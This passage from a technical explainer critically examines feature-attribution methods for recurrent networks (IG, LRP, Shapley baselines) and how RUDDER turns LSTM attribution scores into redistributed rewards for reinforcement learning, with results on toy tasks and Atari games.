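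Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their method on a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with one hidden unit. The first three values of each sequence were close to 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the rest were noise around zero. The GRU classified 98.94% of sequences correctly. To check the scores, they took a million test sequences, replaced one value at a time with noise around zero, and counted how many predictions changed.

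| Value | Average causal effect | IG | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The paper concludes that the GRU ignored the third value and that IG was wrong to score it. But the three values are redundant, so replacing one at a time can't show whether the GRU ignores a value or can use the others instead. Replacing two or three together would have been more informative. The heatmaps also showed only positive scores, so the zero could actually be a negative score. The average causal effect was highest for the second value, although replacing it changed only 9 predictions. The test therefore doesn't clearly favour either method.

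They also applied the simulation to an LSTM that predicts flight data. In one flight, a slippery runway had kept the pilot from braking in time. For the aircraft's sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown, four measurements from the preceding seven seconds had high scores, including pitch and roll. A normal flight showed no such pattern, and IG showed no clear difference between the two flights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that their scores agree with the flight recorder's report. This is useful outside evidence, but it comes from only one unusual flight. And the scores pointed to movements of the aircraft, not to the slippery runway, which the report identified.

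### Setting absent inputs or inferring them

Any method that removes an input must put something in its place, and researchers have disagreed about what that should be when computing Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output when inputs are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. At each step, the output is averaged over possible values of the inputs not yet added. Those values can come from the whole dataset or only from cases that match the inputs already added.

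Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for drawing the values of absent inputs from the data as a whole. Their example is the function $F = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, with data in which the two inputs are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. Suppose both are 1. With neither input present, the expected output is ½. If we add $x_2$ first and condition on it, we can infer that $x_1$ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1 and $x_2$ gets ½. If we add $x_2$ second, it gets zero. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, ¼, although the function doesn't use it. If we instead set $x_2$ and let $x_1$ vary as it does across all the data, $x_2$ gets zero in both orders.

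Janzing and colleagues give a causal justification. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. We can change one of these numbers without changing the object or the other inputs. To calculate the effect on the output, we need to know only that the inputs cause the output, which is true by construction. They state that their argument doesn't concern causal relations outside the computer.

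They also compared the two choices on linear functions, taking each input's weight times its distance from its mean as the known answer. Setting the inputs came closer to this answer, but for a linear function it gives exactly that product, so the result mainly shows how far conditioning departs from that definition.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the scores came from setting absent features than when they came from conditioning. An applicant who wants a different decision from this model therefore needs the scores that come from setting absent features.

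In their second test, they used real gene activity data from leukaemia patients to simulate drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because conditioning spreads credit to correlated genes that the model left out. This helps in choosing genes to test in the laboratory, but the test is still necessary because a correlated gene can get credit without having any effect.

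Setting inputs can also create combinations that could never occur, a concern raised in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that this can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features, and a proposal by Frye and colleagues to restrict the method to realistic combinations. Still, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for Shapley values, set absent features by default.

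The problem is especially difficult for sequences because neighbouring steps are closely related. Replacing one January day's temperature with that of a random day may give it a summer temperature. Inferring the temperature from neighbouring days avoids this, but can give credit to a day that the network ignores. For claims about the network, setting inputs seems better justified than inferring them, as long as the network behaves sensibly on the resulting sequences.

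Neither choice solves the breakfast problem, because the network does subtract the effect of breakfast. Martin and Haufe's method gives breakfast a score of zero, but it needs a causal graph of the real variables, which the network and its training data generally can't provide.

### When the scores are no better than guessing

A positive score from IG or from SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, does not guarantee that raising the input raises the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail badly.

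The theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Suppose someone knows an input's score and wants to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour when that input changes by up to $\delta$. For example, the output might rise in one and fall in the other. The theorem has two conditions:

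- The input can take values beyond this range, and the baseline has some probability of lying there.
- The class of possible models includes every function that follows either description within the range and is made of two linear pieces outside it.

Under these conditions, any test based only on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the test's worst-case rate of correct answers on models that fit one description, and specificity is the same rate on models that fit the other. For example, if the test always recognises a rising output, there are models with a falling output that it always gets wrong. Tossing a coin gives ½ for both rates, which is as good as the theorem allows.

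A function with one input shows why, since completeness requires that input's score to equal $F(x) - F(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Take $x = 1$ and $x' = 0$. The function $F(x) = x$ gets a score of 1 and is rising at $x = 1$. A function that rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$, also gets a score of 1, but it is falling at $x = 1$. The score is the total change in output from the baseline, which is the same however the function rises and falls in between.

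Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions exactly. A standard LSTM uses smooth squashing functions, so it can only approximate the sharp corners and doesn't strictly meet the second condition. It could probably come close enough for the same problem to arise.

The theorem doesn't apply to a class that contains only linear models, for which most methods recover the behaviour correctly. The plain gradient also remains reliable for small enough changes. LRP falls outside the theorem because its scores depend on the network's internal structure as well as the function it computes, but that doesn't show that LRP would do better. The theorem concerns the worst case in a large class of models, so it doesn't prove that the scores mislead on any particular trained network. Someone who knows more about the network, such as that its output never falls when rainfall rises, may be able to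 draw conclusions from the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or size of the change in the output. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The study didn't include recurrent networks, and it computed IG with only 20 points.

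Their alternative is to test the network directly by changing its inputs and running it again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether small changes to ten inputs can noticeably affect a model that has a limit on how steeply its output can change. Narrower questions can take far fewer runs. A forecaster needs only one extra run to find out how an LSTM's flood forecast would change with 10% more rain last week.

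### River flow, brain scans and intensive care

*NeuralHydrology* used IG to divide an LSTM's river-flow prediction among 1,825 weather measurements. The same method can explain the activity of a unit inside the network. In both cases, the scores describe how the trained LSTM computed values from the weather measurements. We know from physics and measurements, not from these scores, that rain and melting snow feed rivers.

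Suppose temperature gets a high score in spring. The LSTM may have learned that warmth melts snow, or it may use temperature as a sign of the season. Both would produce the same heatmap. To tell them apart, researchers could change the temperature while keeping other seasonal signals fixed, compare basins with and without snow, and check the forecasts in unusually warm winters. Evidence that snow melted would have to come from snow measurements.

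*Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) describes such models in terms of processes instead of single measurements. Its method compresses an LSTM's internal states into a small set of concepts, such as snowmelt and flash floods, and reconstructs the flow predictions from them. If the reconstruction is accurate, the concepts capture much of what the LSTM computes. But a concept called "Snowmelt" is a pattern inside a model, and it needs the same outside evidence as a high temperature score.

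In brain research, the inputs are usually effects of the target rather than its causes, because the task a person performs affects their brain activity. *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (2018) introduced DeepLight, which uses an LSTM to identify a person's mental state from a brain scan and LRP to score the parts of the scan. A high score for a region means that its signal contributed to the network's answer, but it doesn't show that the person needs that region for the task. To test that, researchers would have to disrupt or stimulate the region and observe the person's performance.

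DeepLight's scores cover only scans that the network classified correctly, on the grounds that we can't otherwise assume it learned a meaningful connection. This excludes obvious failures, but a network can be right for the wrong reason, for instance by detecting that people move their heads more during one task. A region could also be a suppressor, which helps the network subtract noise from another region. According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), the researchers smoothed the scores and averaged them over scans and people to make group maps. Averaging removes random variation but not a bias that all the scans share.

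The order in which DeepLight reads slices of the brain could cause such a bias. According to the survey, its LSTM captures relations within and across slices, so its steps are positions in space. If scores fade for early steps, as they do in some LSTMs, regions in the first slices could score too low in every person. A simple check would be to read the slices in the opposite order and compare the maps.

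In the brain-scan experiment by Ismail and colleagues, the LSTM's heatmap mostly highlighted the rest period, and only a separate test showed that this was misleading. Without that test, a researcher could have mistaken the heatmap for a discovery about the resting brain.

In intensive care, medical knowledge supports the high scores for lactate in Jang and colleagues' GRU, but only as a predictor of death. Lowering lactate might not save the patient, because lactate often rises when the body is short of oxygen and may only be a sign of the danger. Scores for treatments are even harder to interpret, because doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a network can learn to associate a helpful drug with death. Haufe and colleagues warn against using scores to choose treatments, because changing an input may improve the predicted outcome without improving the patient's health.

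## How are attribution scores turned into rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a program can pass attribution scores directly to an agent as rewards. Unlike a doctor, who can ignore a doubtful heatmap, the agent changes its behaviour to earn more reward even when the scores are doubtful.

An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. At each step, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return (total reward).

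Many methods do this by estimating action values. The action value $q(s,a)$ is the sum of rewards the agent can expect from now on if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. It has two parts:

$$q(s,a) = \text{expected reward for this step} + \text{expected future rewards}$$

The agent can estimate the first part by averaging the rewards it gets right after the action. The second part is harder to estimate because it depends on everything that may happen later. In the coin game, the whole return arrives at the end, so picking up the bag earns nothing at the time and all of its value is in the second part.

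### Why late rewards slow learning

There are two standard ways to estimate future rewards, and a long delay causes trouble for both.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the agent's own estimate for the next step. After each step, it adjusts the action value by

$$q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the step and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose all estimates start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the only reward is 100 at the end. In the first episode, the estimate for the last step rises to 10 and the others stay at 0. If the agent takes the same path again, the estimate for the second-to-last step rises to 1, and in the third episode the one before it rises to 0.1. News of the reward travels back one step per episode, and each first adjustment is a tenth of the one before. Until enough news arrives,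 the early estimates are biased towards their starting value of 0.

Eligibility traces speed this up by adjusting many earlier steps at once, but the adjustment shrinks by a constant factor for every step back. With a typical factor of 0.9, the adjustment 50 steps before the reward is about 0.5% of its full size. Gradients in a simple recurrent network shrink in the same way.

Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends and averages the returns that followed each action. This avoids the bias, but the average is noisy. If single returns have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ returns has variance $\sigma^2/n$. For example, if one action is worth 1 more than another and unrelated events give the returns a standard deviation of 20, the agent has to try each action about 3,200 times before the difference is twice its standard error.

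Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that randomness in a late reward adds noise to the estimates for all earlier states that can lead to it. If every state has three possible predecessors, the noise reaches 3 states one step back, 9 two steps back and 27 three steps back. This growth is exponential at first and becomes linear once nearly every state is affected.

They introduce their remedy with the example of a watch repairer deciding whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. The repairer knows the sale price but not the repair and delivery costs. Delivery costs depend partly on the brand, through packing for example, and partly on snow and traffic, which are irrelevant to the decision. If the repairer knew the brand's average delivery cost, they could add it to the repair bill right away and judge the decision by averaging those bills, with no future cost left to estimate.

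### The steps of RUDDER

RUDDER tries to do the same for any task with late rewards:

1. The agent plays episodes and stores complete records of them, with their returns.
2. An LSTM learns to predict the return from the record of states and actions.
3. An attribution method divides the predicted return among the steps.
4. Each step's share becomes its reward and replaces the original reward.
5. A correction makes the new rewards sum to the true return.
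6. The agent learns from the new rewards. As its policy changes, it produces new episodes, and the cycle repeats.

The second step turns a reinforcement learning problem into ordinary supervised learning. The episodes are over and their returns are known, so the LSTM can learn which patterns, such as snow on the delivery route, go with high or low returns. In the full version of RUDDER, the LSTM is trained more often on episodes whose returns it predicted badly, because these may contain a reward it hasn't learned about yet.

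The correction is simple. If $G$ is the true return and $h_t$ is the share of step $t$, the amount still missing is

$$G - \sum_t h_t$$

Suppose an episode of the coin game has a return of 2 but the LSTM predicts only 1.7. RUDDER can give the missing 0.3 as an extra reward after the last step or add 0.1 to the reward at each of the three steps. Even a perfect LSTM's predictions need correcting if the reward is partly random. When a task gives a reward of 1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, the best prediction is 500, and the correction is +500 or −500.

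The LSTM also needs input that shows what changed at each step. Suppose an agent has to find a key that opens a treasure room, and every state shows whether it has the key. The LSTM could then predict the return from the last state alone, and the step when the agent picked up the key might get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. To avoid it, they give the LSTM the differences between consecutive states and actions. The key then appears in the input only at the step when the agent picks it up, so the LSTM has to remember that step.

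### Why the best policies stay the same

Changing an agent's rewards may cause it to learn a different task. RUDDER avoids this in principle by keeping the return of every episode the same.

Two versions of a task are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that reward redistribution always produces a return-equivalent task, and that return-equivalent tasks have the same optimal policies. The proof is short. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

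$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \sum_{e} p_\pi(e)\, G(e)$$

where $e$ runs over all possible episodes, $p_\pi(e)$ is the probability of an episode under the policy, and $G(e)$ is its return. The probability depends on the policy and on how the environment responds to actions, but not on the rewards. Redistribution moves rewards between steps without changing their sum, so $G(e)$ stays the same too. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, and whichever policy had the highest one before still has it.

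The proof doesn't require the shares to be sensible. A rule that gave the whole return at the second step of every episode would also keep the optimal policies. Bad attribution scores therefore don't change which policies are optimal under RUDDER, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn one of them.

### The ideal redistribution

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of all future rewards is zero. This makes learning much easier, because the agent can estimate an action's value by averaging the reward it gets immediately after that action, without having to estimate later rewards.

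Let $q_t$ be the action value at step $t$ in the original task, where the only reward comes at the end. They prove that a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward for each step equals the change in action value:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = q_t - q_{t-1}$$

The theorem covers redistributions in which a step's expected reward depends only on that step and the one before.

The changes leave no expected future reward because the original task gives no reward between steps $t-1$ and $t$, so $q_{t-1}$ is already the average of $q_t$ over everything that could happen next. Some changes will be positive and others negative, but seen from step $t-1$, the change at step $t$ averages zero, and so does every later change.

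The converse also holds. If the expected future reward is always zero, the rewards up to step $t$ must add up to the expected return of the whole episode, $q_t$. The rewards up to the previous step add up to $q_{t-1}$, so the reward for step $t$ must be $q_t - q_{t-1}$.

In a task that ends in success (a return of 1) or failure (a return of 0), the ideal reward for a step is the change in the probability of success. *Blog post to RUDDER*, by ml-jku, the group that developed the method, compares this to a ledger of expected rewards. Whenever the expected total changes, the agent immediately receives the difference as a positive or negative reward, which returns the balance to zero.

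Within any state, the new action values differ from the old ones by the same amount for every action, so an action that was better than another is still better by the same margin.

A drawback is that the redistributed reward for a step also depends on the preceding step, whereas in standard theory it depends only on the current state and action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, in general, no redistribution can meet that condition and also be optimal.

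### Three ways to divide the return

Any attribution method can supply the shares, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider three. With integrated gradients (IG) or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the LSTM processes the whole episode, and the method then divides the LSTM's final prediction among the steps. The baseline in IG or the biases in LRP can keep the scores from summing to the return, in which case the correction makes up the difference.

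The third way is to use prediction differences. The LSTM predicts the final return after every step, using only what has happened so far, and the reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

$$h_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$. This method needs no backward pass, and the shares always sum to the last prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel. If the predictions are accurate, $g_t$ equals the action value $q_t$, and the prediction differences are the ideal rewards. RUDDER normally uses this method, partly because IG and LRP use later steps to score earlier ones, which makes the rewards noisier.

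For example, suppose the agent in the three-step coin game gets the bag in half of all episodes, then gets both coins in half of those and none in the rest. Before the first step, the expected return is 0.5, since a quarter of all episodes earn 2. It rises to 1 once the agent has the bag, and to 2 after the first coin, because the second coin always follows.

| Episode | Predicted at the start | Change at step 1 | Change at step 2 | Change at step 3 | Return |
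|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bag | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bag, no coins | 0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bag and both coins | 0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | 2 |

The agent gets a reward as soon as it picks up the bag, whether or not it later finds coins. If it then misses the first coin, it loses 1 at that step. After picking up the bag, the agent is equally likely to get +1 or −1 next, so its expected future reward is zero, as the theorem requires.

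The 0.5 predicted at the start doesn't depend on any action. RUDDER adds it to the first step's reward, so that reward becomes 1 if the agent picks up the bag and 0 if it doesn't. In the episode with all three pickups, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. For the same episode, IG with a zero baseline gave 1, ½ and ½, and LRP-all gave 0, 1 and 1.

Taking the second coin gets no reward here, although the return would be 1 lower without it. Once the agent takes the first coin, it is certain to take the second, so taking the second doesn't change the prediction. If only half of the agents that took the first coin also took the second, the prediction would start at 0.375 and rise by 0.375 at the bag, 0.75 at the first coin and 0.5 at the second. The reward for a step therefore depends on what agents usually do next, as well as on what happened in the episode. This is one reason RUDDER keeps updating the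 redistribution as the policy changes.

### Why the predictor is an LSTM

In the task with the key, the expected return rises when the agent takes the key and again when it opens the door. In between, it may stay the same for thousands of steps. ml-jku describes the expected return in such tasks as a step function and argues that a network with memory, such as an LSTM, can learn it from few examples because it only has to recognise and store the two events. A feed-forward network has to work out from every image whether the agent has the key.

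Small prediction errors matter a lot when each reward is the difference between consecutive predictions. Suppose the true expected return is 0.8 at two consecutive steps. If the network predicts 0.9 both times, the errors cancel and the reward is correctly zero. If it predicts 0.9 and then 0.7, the agent receives a false reward of -0.2. An LSTM makes consecutive predictions from nearly the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar. Arjona-Medina and colleagues expect feed-forward networks to produce many more such false rewards.

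The researchers first tried using the LSTM's predictions of the expected return directly as value estimates, but this failed. According to ml-jku, the LSTM's early predictions were still too inaccurate to learn from when RUDDER had already solved one of the test tasks. Returns vary too much to predict well near the start of an episode.

Prediction is easier near the end, and the LSTM can predict well there only if it has stored the important early events. Once it stores an event, its prediction changes at that step, and the agent gets a reward there. So the change can identify the right step long before the prediction is accurate.

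### Results on small test tasks

The results below are from the final version of RUDDER (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The figures in earlier preprints differ.

Three artificial tasks each target a weakness of existing methods. All are small enough that a table can hold a value for every state-action pair, and RUDDER used prediction differences in all three.

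In Grid World, a bomb explodes at the end of the episode. The agent can run away at once, which earns small immediate rewards, or defuse the bomb first, which loses a little reward at every step but earns a reward of 1,000 half the time. RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb in fewer episodes than TD learning, Monte Carlo learning and Monte Carlo tree search at every delay tested.

In The Choice, only the first action matters. It determines whether the final reward includes a bonus, but later random events add or subtract amounts that average zero. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed over 100 runs. Q-learning is a TD method, used here with eligibility traces.

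| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay. At 50 steps it needed 3,884 episodes, compared with 73,243 for Monte Carlo.

These figures don't show exponential growth in Q-learning's time, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe RUDDER as exponentially faster than Q-learning as the delay grows. Q-learning's time rose by a factor of 2.6 when the delay doubled from 10 to 20, and by 2.7 when it doubled again to 40 (466,531 episodes). With exponential growth, the second factor would have been 6.7. They prove that the first adjustment to an early estimate is exponentially small, but later adjustments are larger, which may explain the difference. RUDDER is still much faster, by a factor of 19 at a delay of 10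 and 83 at a delay of 30.

In Trace-Back, the agent has to move up and then right. This gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair of moves gives 50 immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, two versions of RUDDER needed about 1,050 and 1,160 episodes, compared with 186,874 for Q-learning.

The comparison on this task also included reward shaping, an older technique that adds extra rewards along the way but leaves the original delayed reward in place, so the agent still has to learn about that reward across the whole delay. The best shaping method needed 35,852 episodes, even though its extra rewards came from RUDDER's own LSTM. Monte Carlo learning was not included, although it can solve this task very quickly according to the paper's appendix. The result therefore shows an advantage only over methods that pass information back step by step.

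All these comparisons count episodes rather than computing time, and RUDDER has to train an LSTM as well as an agent. A further task in the appendix used LRP instead of prediction differences, on an LSTM with five memory cells.

### Results on Atari games

The larger test covered 52 Atari video games. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, and compared the combination with PPO alone. Both agents used the same exploration strategy and the same settings, which the researchers had tuned for PPO alone. Each agent trained on 200 million frames per game, with three random seeds.

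The LSTM had 64 memory cells and no forget or output gates. Its input combined the current frame with the difference from the previous one, and it processed 500 frames at a time. Because many of these games give rewards along the way, the researchers had the LSTM predict the total reward at the end, which required it to keep track of what the agent had already earned.

RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 of the 52 games and had the higher final score in 29. Neither count alone is strong evidence that RUDDER is better. If each game were a coin toss between the two methods, RUDDER would win at least 29 games about a quarter of the time and at least 32 about 6% of the time.

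The advantage is much clearer in four games the researchers chose for their delayed rewards. The last column gives the number of frames between the reward and the first action related to it.

| Game | PPO with RUDDER | PPO alone | Delay in frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 192 | 56 | 200 |
| Solaris | 1,827 | 616 | 122 |
| Venture | 1,350 | 820 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 4,770 | 1,616 | 272 |

In Bowling, the player can steer the ball while it rolls but scores only after the roll ends. ml-jku describes a recording in which RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that curved the ball towards the pins and gave negative rewards when some pins were left standing.

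These four games are probably among RUDDER's 29 wins. If so, RUDDER won 25 of the other 48 games and lost 23. That fits the researchers' expectation that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, since training the LSTM takes extra time and the redistribution can introduce false rewards.

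## What goes wrong when attribution scores are used as rewards?

Adding RUDDER to PPO made some Atari agents much worse. The final score fell from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero. Arjona-Medina et al. and Arras et al. describe several ways in which attribution scores can fail as rewards, but the game scores alone don't show what went wrong in these two games.

Many of these failures arise because heatmaps and rewards have different purposes. A heatmap explains a finished episode, so it can take everything that happened into account, whereas a reward should reflect how good a choice was when the agent made it. A score can therefore be faithful to the network and still be a poor measure of the agent's choice.

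### Credit that depends on later events

Integrated gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) start from the final prediction, so an action's score can depend on what happened after it. In the three-step coin game, suppose an agent that has the bag is equally likely to get both coins or neither. With a zero baseline, IG gives the bag a score of 1 if the coins follow and 0 if they don't, even though the agent made the same choice in the same situation.

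The average score is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so averaging over about 100 episodes brings the standard error down to 0.05. With accurate prediction differences, the reward for the bag is 1 every time if the starting prediction counts towards the first reward. The LSTM makes its prediction before its input shows whether the coins will follow, so it predicts the average return of 1.

IG still reduces the noise in this game. The return after picking up the bag is 2 or 0, which has a variance of 1, while IG's score for the bag is 1 or 0, which has a variance of 1/4. But Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that IG can also increase the variance. Suppose the game pays a consolation prize of 2 to an agent that has the bag but misses both coins. The return with the bag is now always 2, so one episode is enough to learn the bag's value. If the prize enters the LSTM as a separate event that adds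 to the return, IG still gives the bag 1 in some episodes and 0 in others, so redistribution adds noise to a task that had none.

The noise in LRP scores depends on whether LRP divides the actual return or the LSTM's prediction among the steps. Dividing the actual return passes all its randomness back to the steps. If LRP divides the prediction instead, the randomness in the reward itself goes into a correction at the end, but the scores still vary with later events.

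Arjona-Medina and colleagues changed methods between versions of RUDDER. An early preprint used IG for the Atari games and LRP for a small task called Charge-Discharge. The final version uses prediction differences for Atari and for the three artificial tasks in the main text. Prediction differences also let the agent receive the new rewards while an episode is still running, whereas IG and LRP require the final prediction.

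The only remaining use of LRP is in the Charge-Discharge task, which is now in the appendix. In that task, discharging from the charged state adds 10 to the reward given at the end, whatever the agent does afterwards, so later events can do little to distort the scores.

RUDDER's score in Bowling rose from 109 in the early preprint to 192 in the final version. But the final agents also trained for 200 million frames instead of 12 million, so the increase doesn't show how much the new attribution method helped.

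### The moneybag experiment

Arras and colleagues used the full coin game to see how LRP's product rules would change the rewards. At each step, their LSTM received four binary inputs: one for the moneybag, one for a coin and one for each of the two moves. Its cell had no forget or output gates, so LRP divided relevance only between input gates and cell inputs.

LRP-all gave relevance to the coins the agent collected after picking up the bag, but none to the bag itself. The LSTM had stored the fact that the agent had the bag and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter, and LRP-all gives no relevance to gates. The half rule and the proportional rule passed relevance through the gate to the bag and to the moves that led the agent to it. In another episode, the agent collected coins without the bag, and those coins correctly received no relevance.

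This reverses the earlier ranking, in which LRP-all was the best product rule on film reviews and arithmetic, and the half and proportional rules did badly. But the altered cell has no forget gate that could take half of the relevance at every step. Its cell input also passes through a sigmoid, so the Taylor argument for LRP-all no longer applies.

A score of zero for the bag is defensible as an explanation, since the return came from the coins and the bag was only a precondition, but it is a serious problem as a reward. An agent that considers only immediate rewards has no reason to pick up the bag. An agent that also considers later rewards can learn the bag's value from the coins, but that information has to travel back from the coins to the bag, which is the kind of delay RUDDER is supposed to remove.

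The two rules that find the bag leave a small amount of relevance trapped in the LSTM, particularly at the input gate of the first step. A gate's share normally goes back to the cell outputs of the previous step, but the first step has no such outputs. RUDDER's correction can restore the missing amount, but it can't identify which event should have received it.

Arras and colleagues showed the scores for individual episodes but didn't train an agent on them, so their experiment shows that LRP-all can miss a necessary event, but not how much this slows learning.

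Prediction differences don't need a product rule, because they use only the LSTM's output. But they can also fail to reward the agent for picking up the bag. If training penalises only the error of the last prediction, the LSTM can output 0 until the first coin arrives. Its prediction then doesn't change when the agent picks up the bag.

To prevent this, training also has to penalise errors at earlier steps. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), a study of delayed rewards, describes RUDDER with the following loss:

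$$L = (g_T - G)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(g_t - G)^2$$

Here $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, $G$ is the rescaled return, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the intermediate predictions. Right after the agent picks up the bag, the return could still be 2 or 0, so the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 1. The prediction therefore has to rise when the agent picks up the bag, whichever gate the LSTM uses to store the event.

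### Later states that take the credit

The explaining-away problem arises when later states record earlier events. In the task with the key, RUDDER tries to avoid it by giving the LSTM the second row of this table instead of the first:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (takes key) | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change from the previous state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

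If an LSTM that receives the first row uses only step 5, IG and LRP correctly give step 5 all the credit. This explains the network faithfully, but using the scores as rewards doesn't help, because the agent still gets no reward until the end.

Prediction differences are less vulnerable, because the prediction can rise at step 3, when the key first appears in the state. But a network that can detect the key in every new state gains little from using its memory. Its consecutive predictions then have less in common, so false rewards are more likely.

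The theory behind RUDDER's remedy assumes that the changes at different steps are independent, which is rarely true in a game. For example, the agent can open the door only if it has the key. Let $k$ be 1 if the agent takes the key and $d$ be 1 if it opens the door, and suppose the return is 1 whenever the door opens. The functions $F = d$ and $F = kd$ then give the same return for every episode. With a zero baseline, IG gives the door all the credit under $F = d$ but only half under $F = kd$. Using changes keeps the key's credit from going to later states, but it can still go to a later event.

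Training the LSTM to predict the return at every step also helps here. Before the agent reaches the door, the key is the best available clue to the return, so an LSTM that doesn't use it makes larger errors.

The difference between two video frames shows only what changed, so a treasure chest that stays in place disappears. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore also gave the Atari LSTM the current frame, which brings back some of the information they wanted to remove. They argue that the LSTM still has to keep track of the rewards already earned, because they don't add those rewards to the state. But many Atari games display the score on the screen, so the LSTM may be able to read it instead of remembering how the agent earned it.

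### False rewards from prediction errors

Suppose the LSTM's prediction after step $t$ is $g_t = q_t + e_t$, where $q_t$ is the true expected return and $e_t$ is the error. The reward for the step is then

$$g_t - g_{t-1} = (q_t - q_{t-1}) + (e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The second part is a false reward. If the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and consecutive errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the false reward has a variance of

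$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are independent from step to step, the false rewards have a standard deviation of 0.14. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the false rewards is 0.014. Over 1,000 steps, the absolute values of normally distributed false rewards would add up to about 113 in the first case and 11 in the second, while the whole return might be 1.

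Arjona-Medina and colleagues expect fewer false rewards from an LSTM than from a feed-forward network. Two networks with the same average accuracy can produce rewards of very different quality, and the usual measures of prediction error don't show the difference.

Playing more episodes doesn't necessarily remove false rewards. A trained LSTM makes the same error whenever it receives the same sequence, so the agent can keep getting the same false reward until the LSTM learns to correct it. But when the agent adds up its rewards, all the errors except the first and last cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. RUDDER's correction deals with the remaining two. False rewards are therefore most dangerous for an agent that reacts to each reward separately.

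The correction has a weakness, too. Suppose the LSTM predicts a return of 500 and the agent gets 1,000. The agent may have been lucky, in which case the extra 500 doesn't reflect its actions. But the LSTM may also have missed an important action, and then the extra 500 is a delayed reward that RUDDER has failed to move. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that RUDDER can't distinguish these cases, for example early in training.

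For the Atari games, they rate the LSTM by the error of its last prediction. After rescaling, the largest possible error is 10, and the quality of the LSTM is

$$1 - \frac{|G - g_T|}{2}$$

with negative values set to zero. An error of 1 gives a quality of 0.5, and an error of 2 or more gives 0. This check has the same gap as completeness, since it covers only the total. The predictions can jump up and down throughout an episode and still end at the right value.

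Arjona-Medina and colleagues also concede that LSTMs have problems with very long sequences. Either these problems or false rewards could explain the losses in Gopher and Hero. Finding out would require comparing the redistributed rewards in those games with the true changes in expected return.

### Gates that erase or delay credit

Forget and output gates make heatmaps harder to interpret. When prediction differences are used as rewards, these gates can also produce rewards at the wrong steps.

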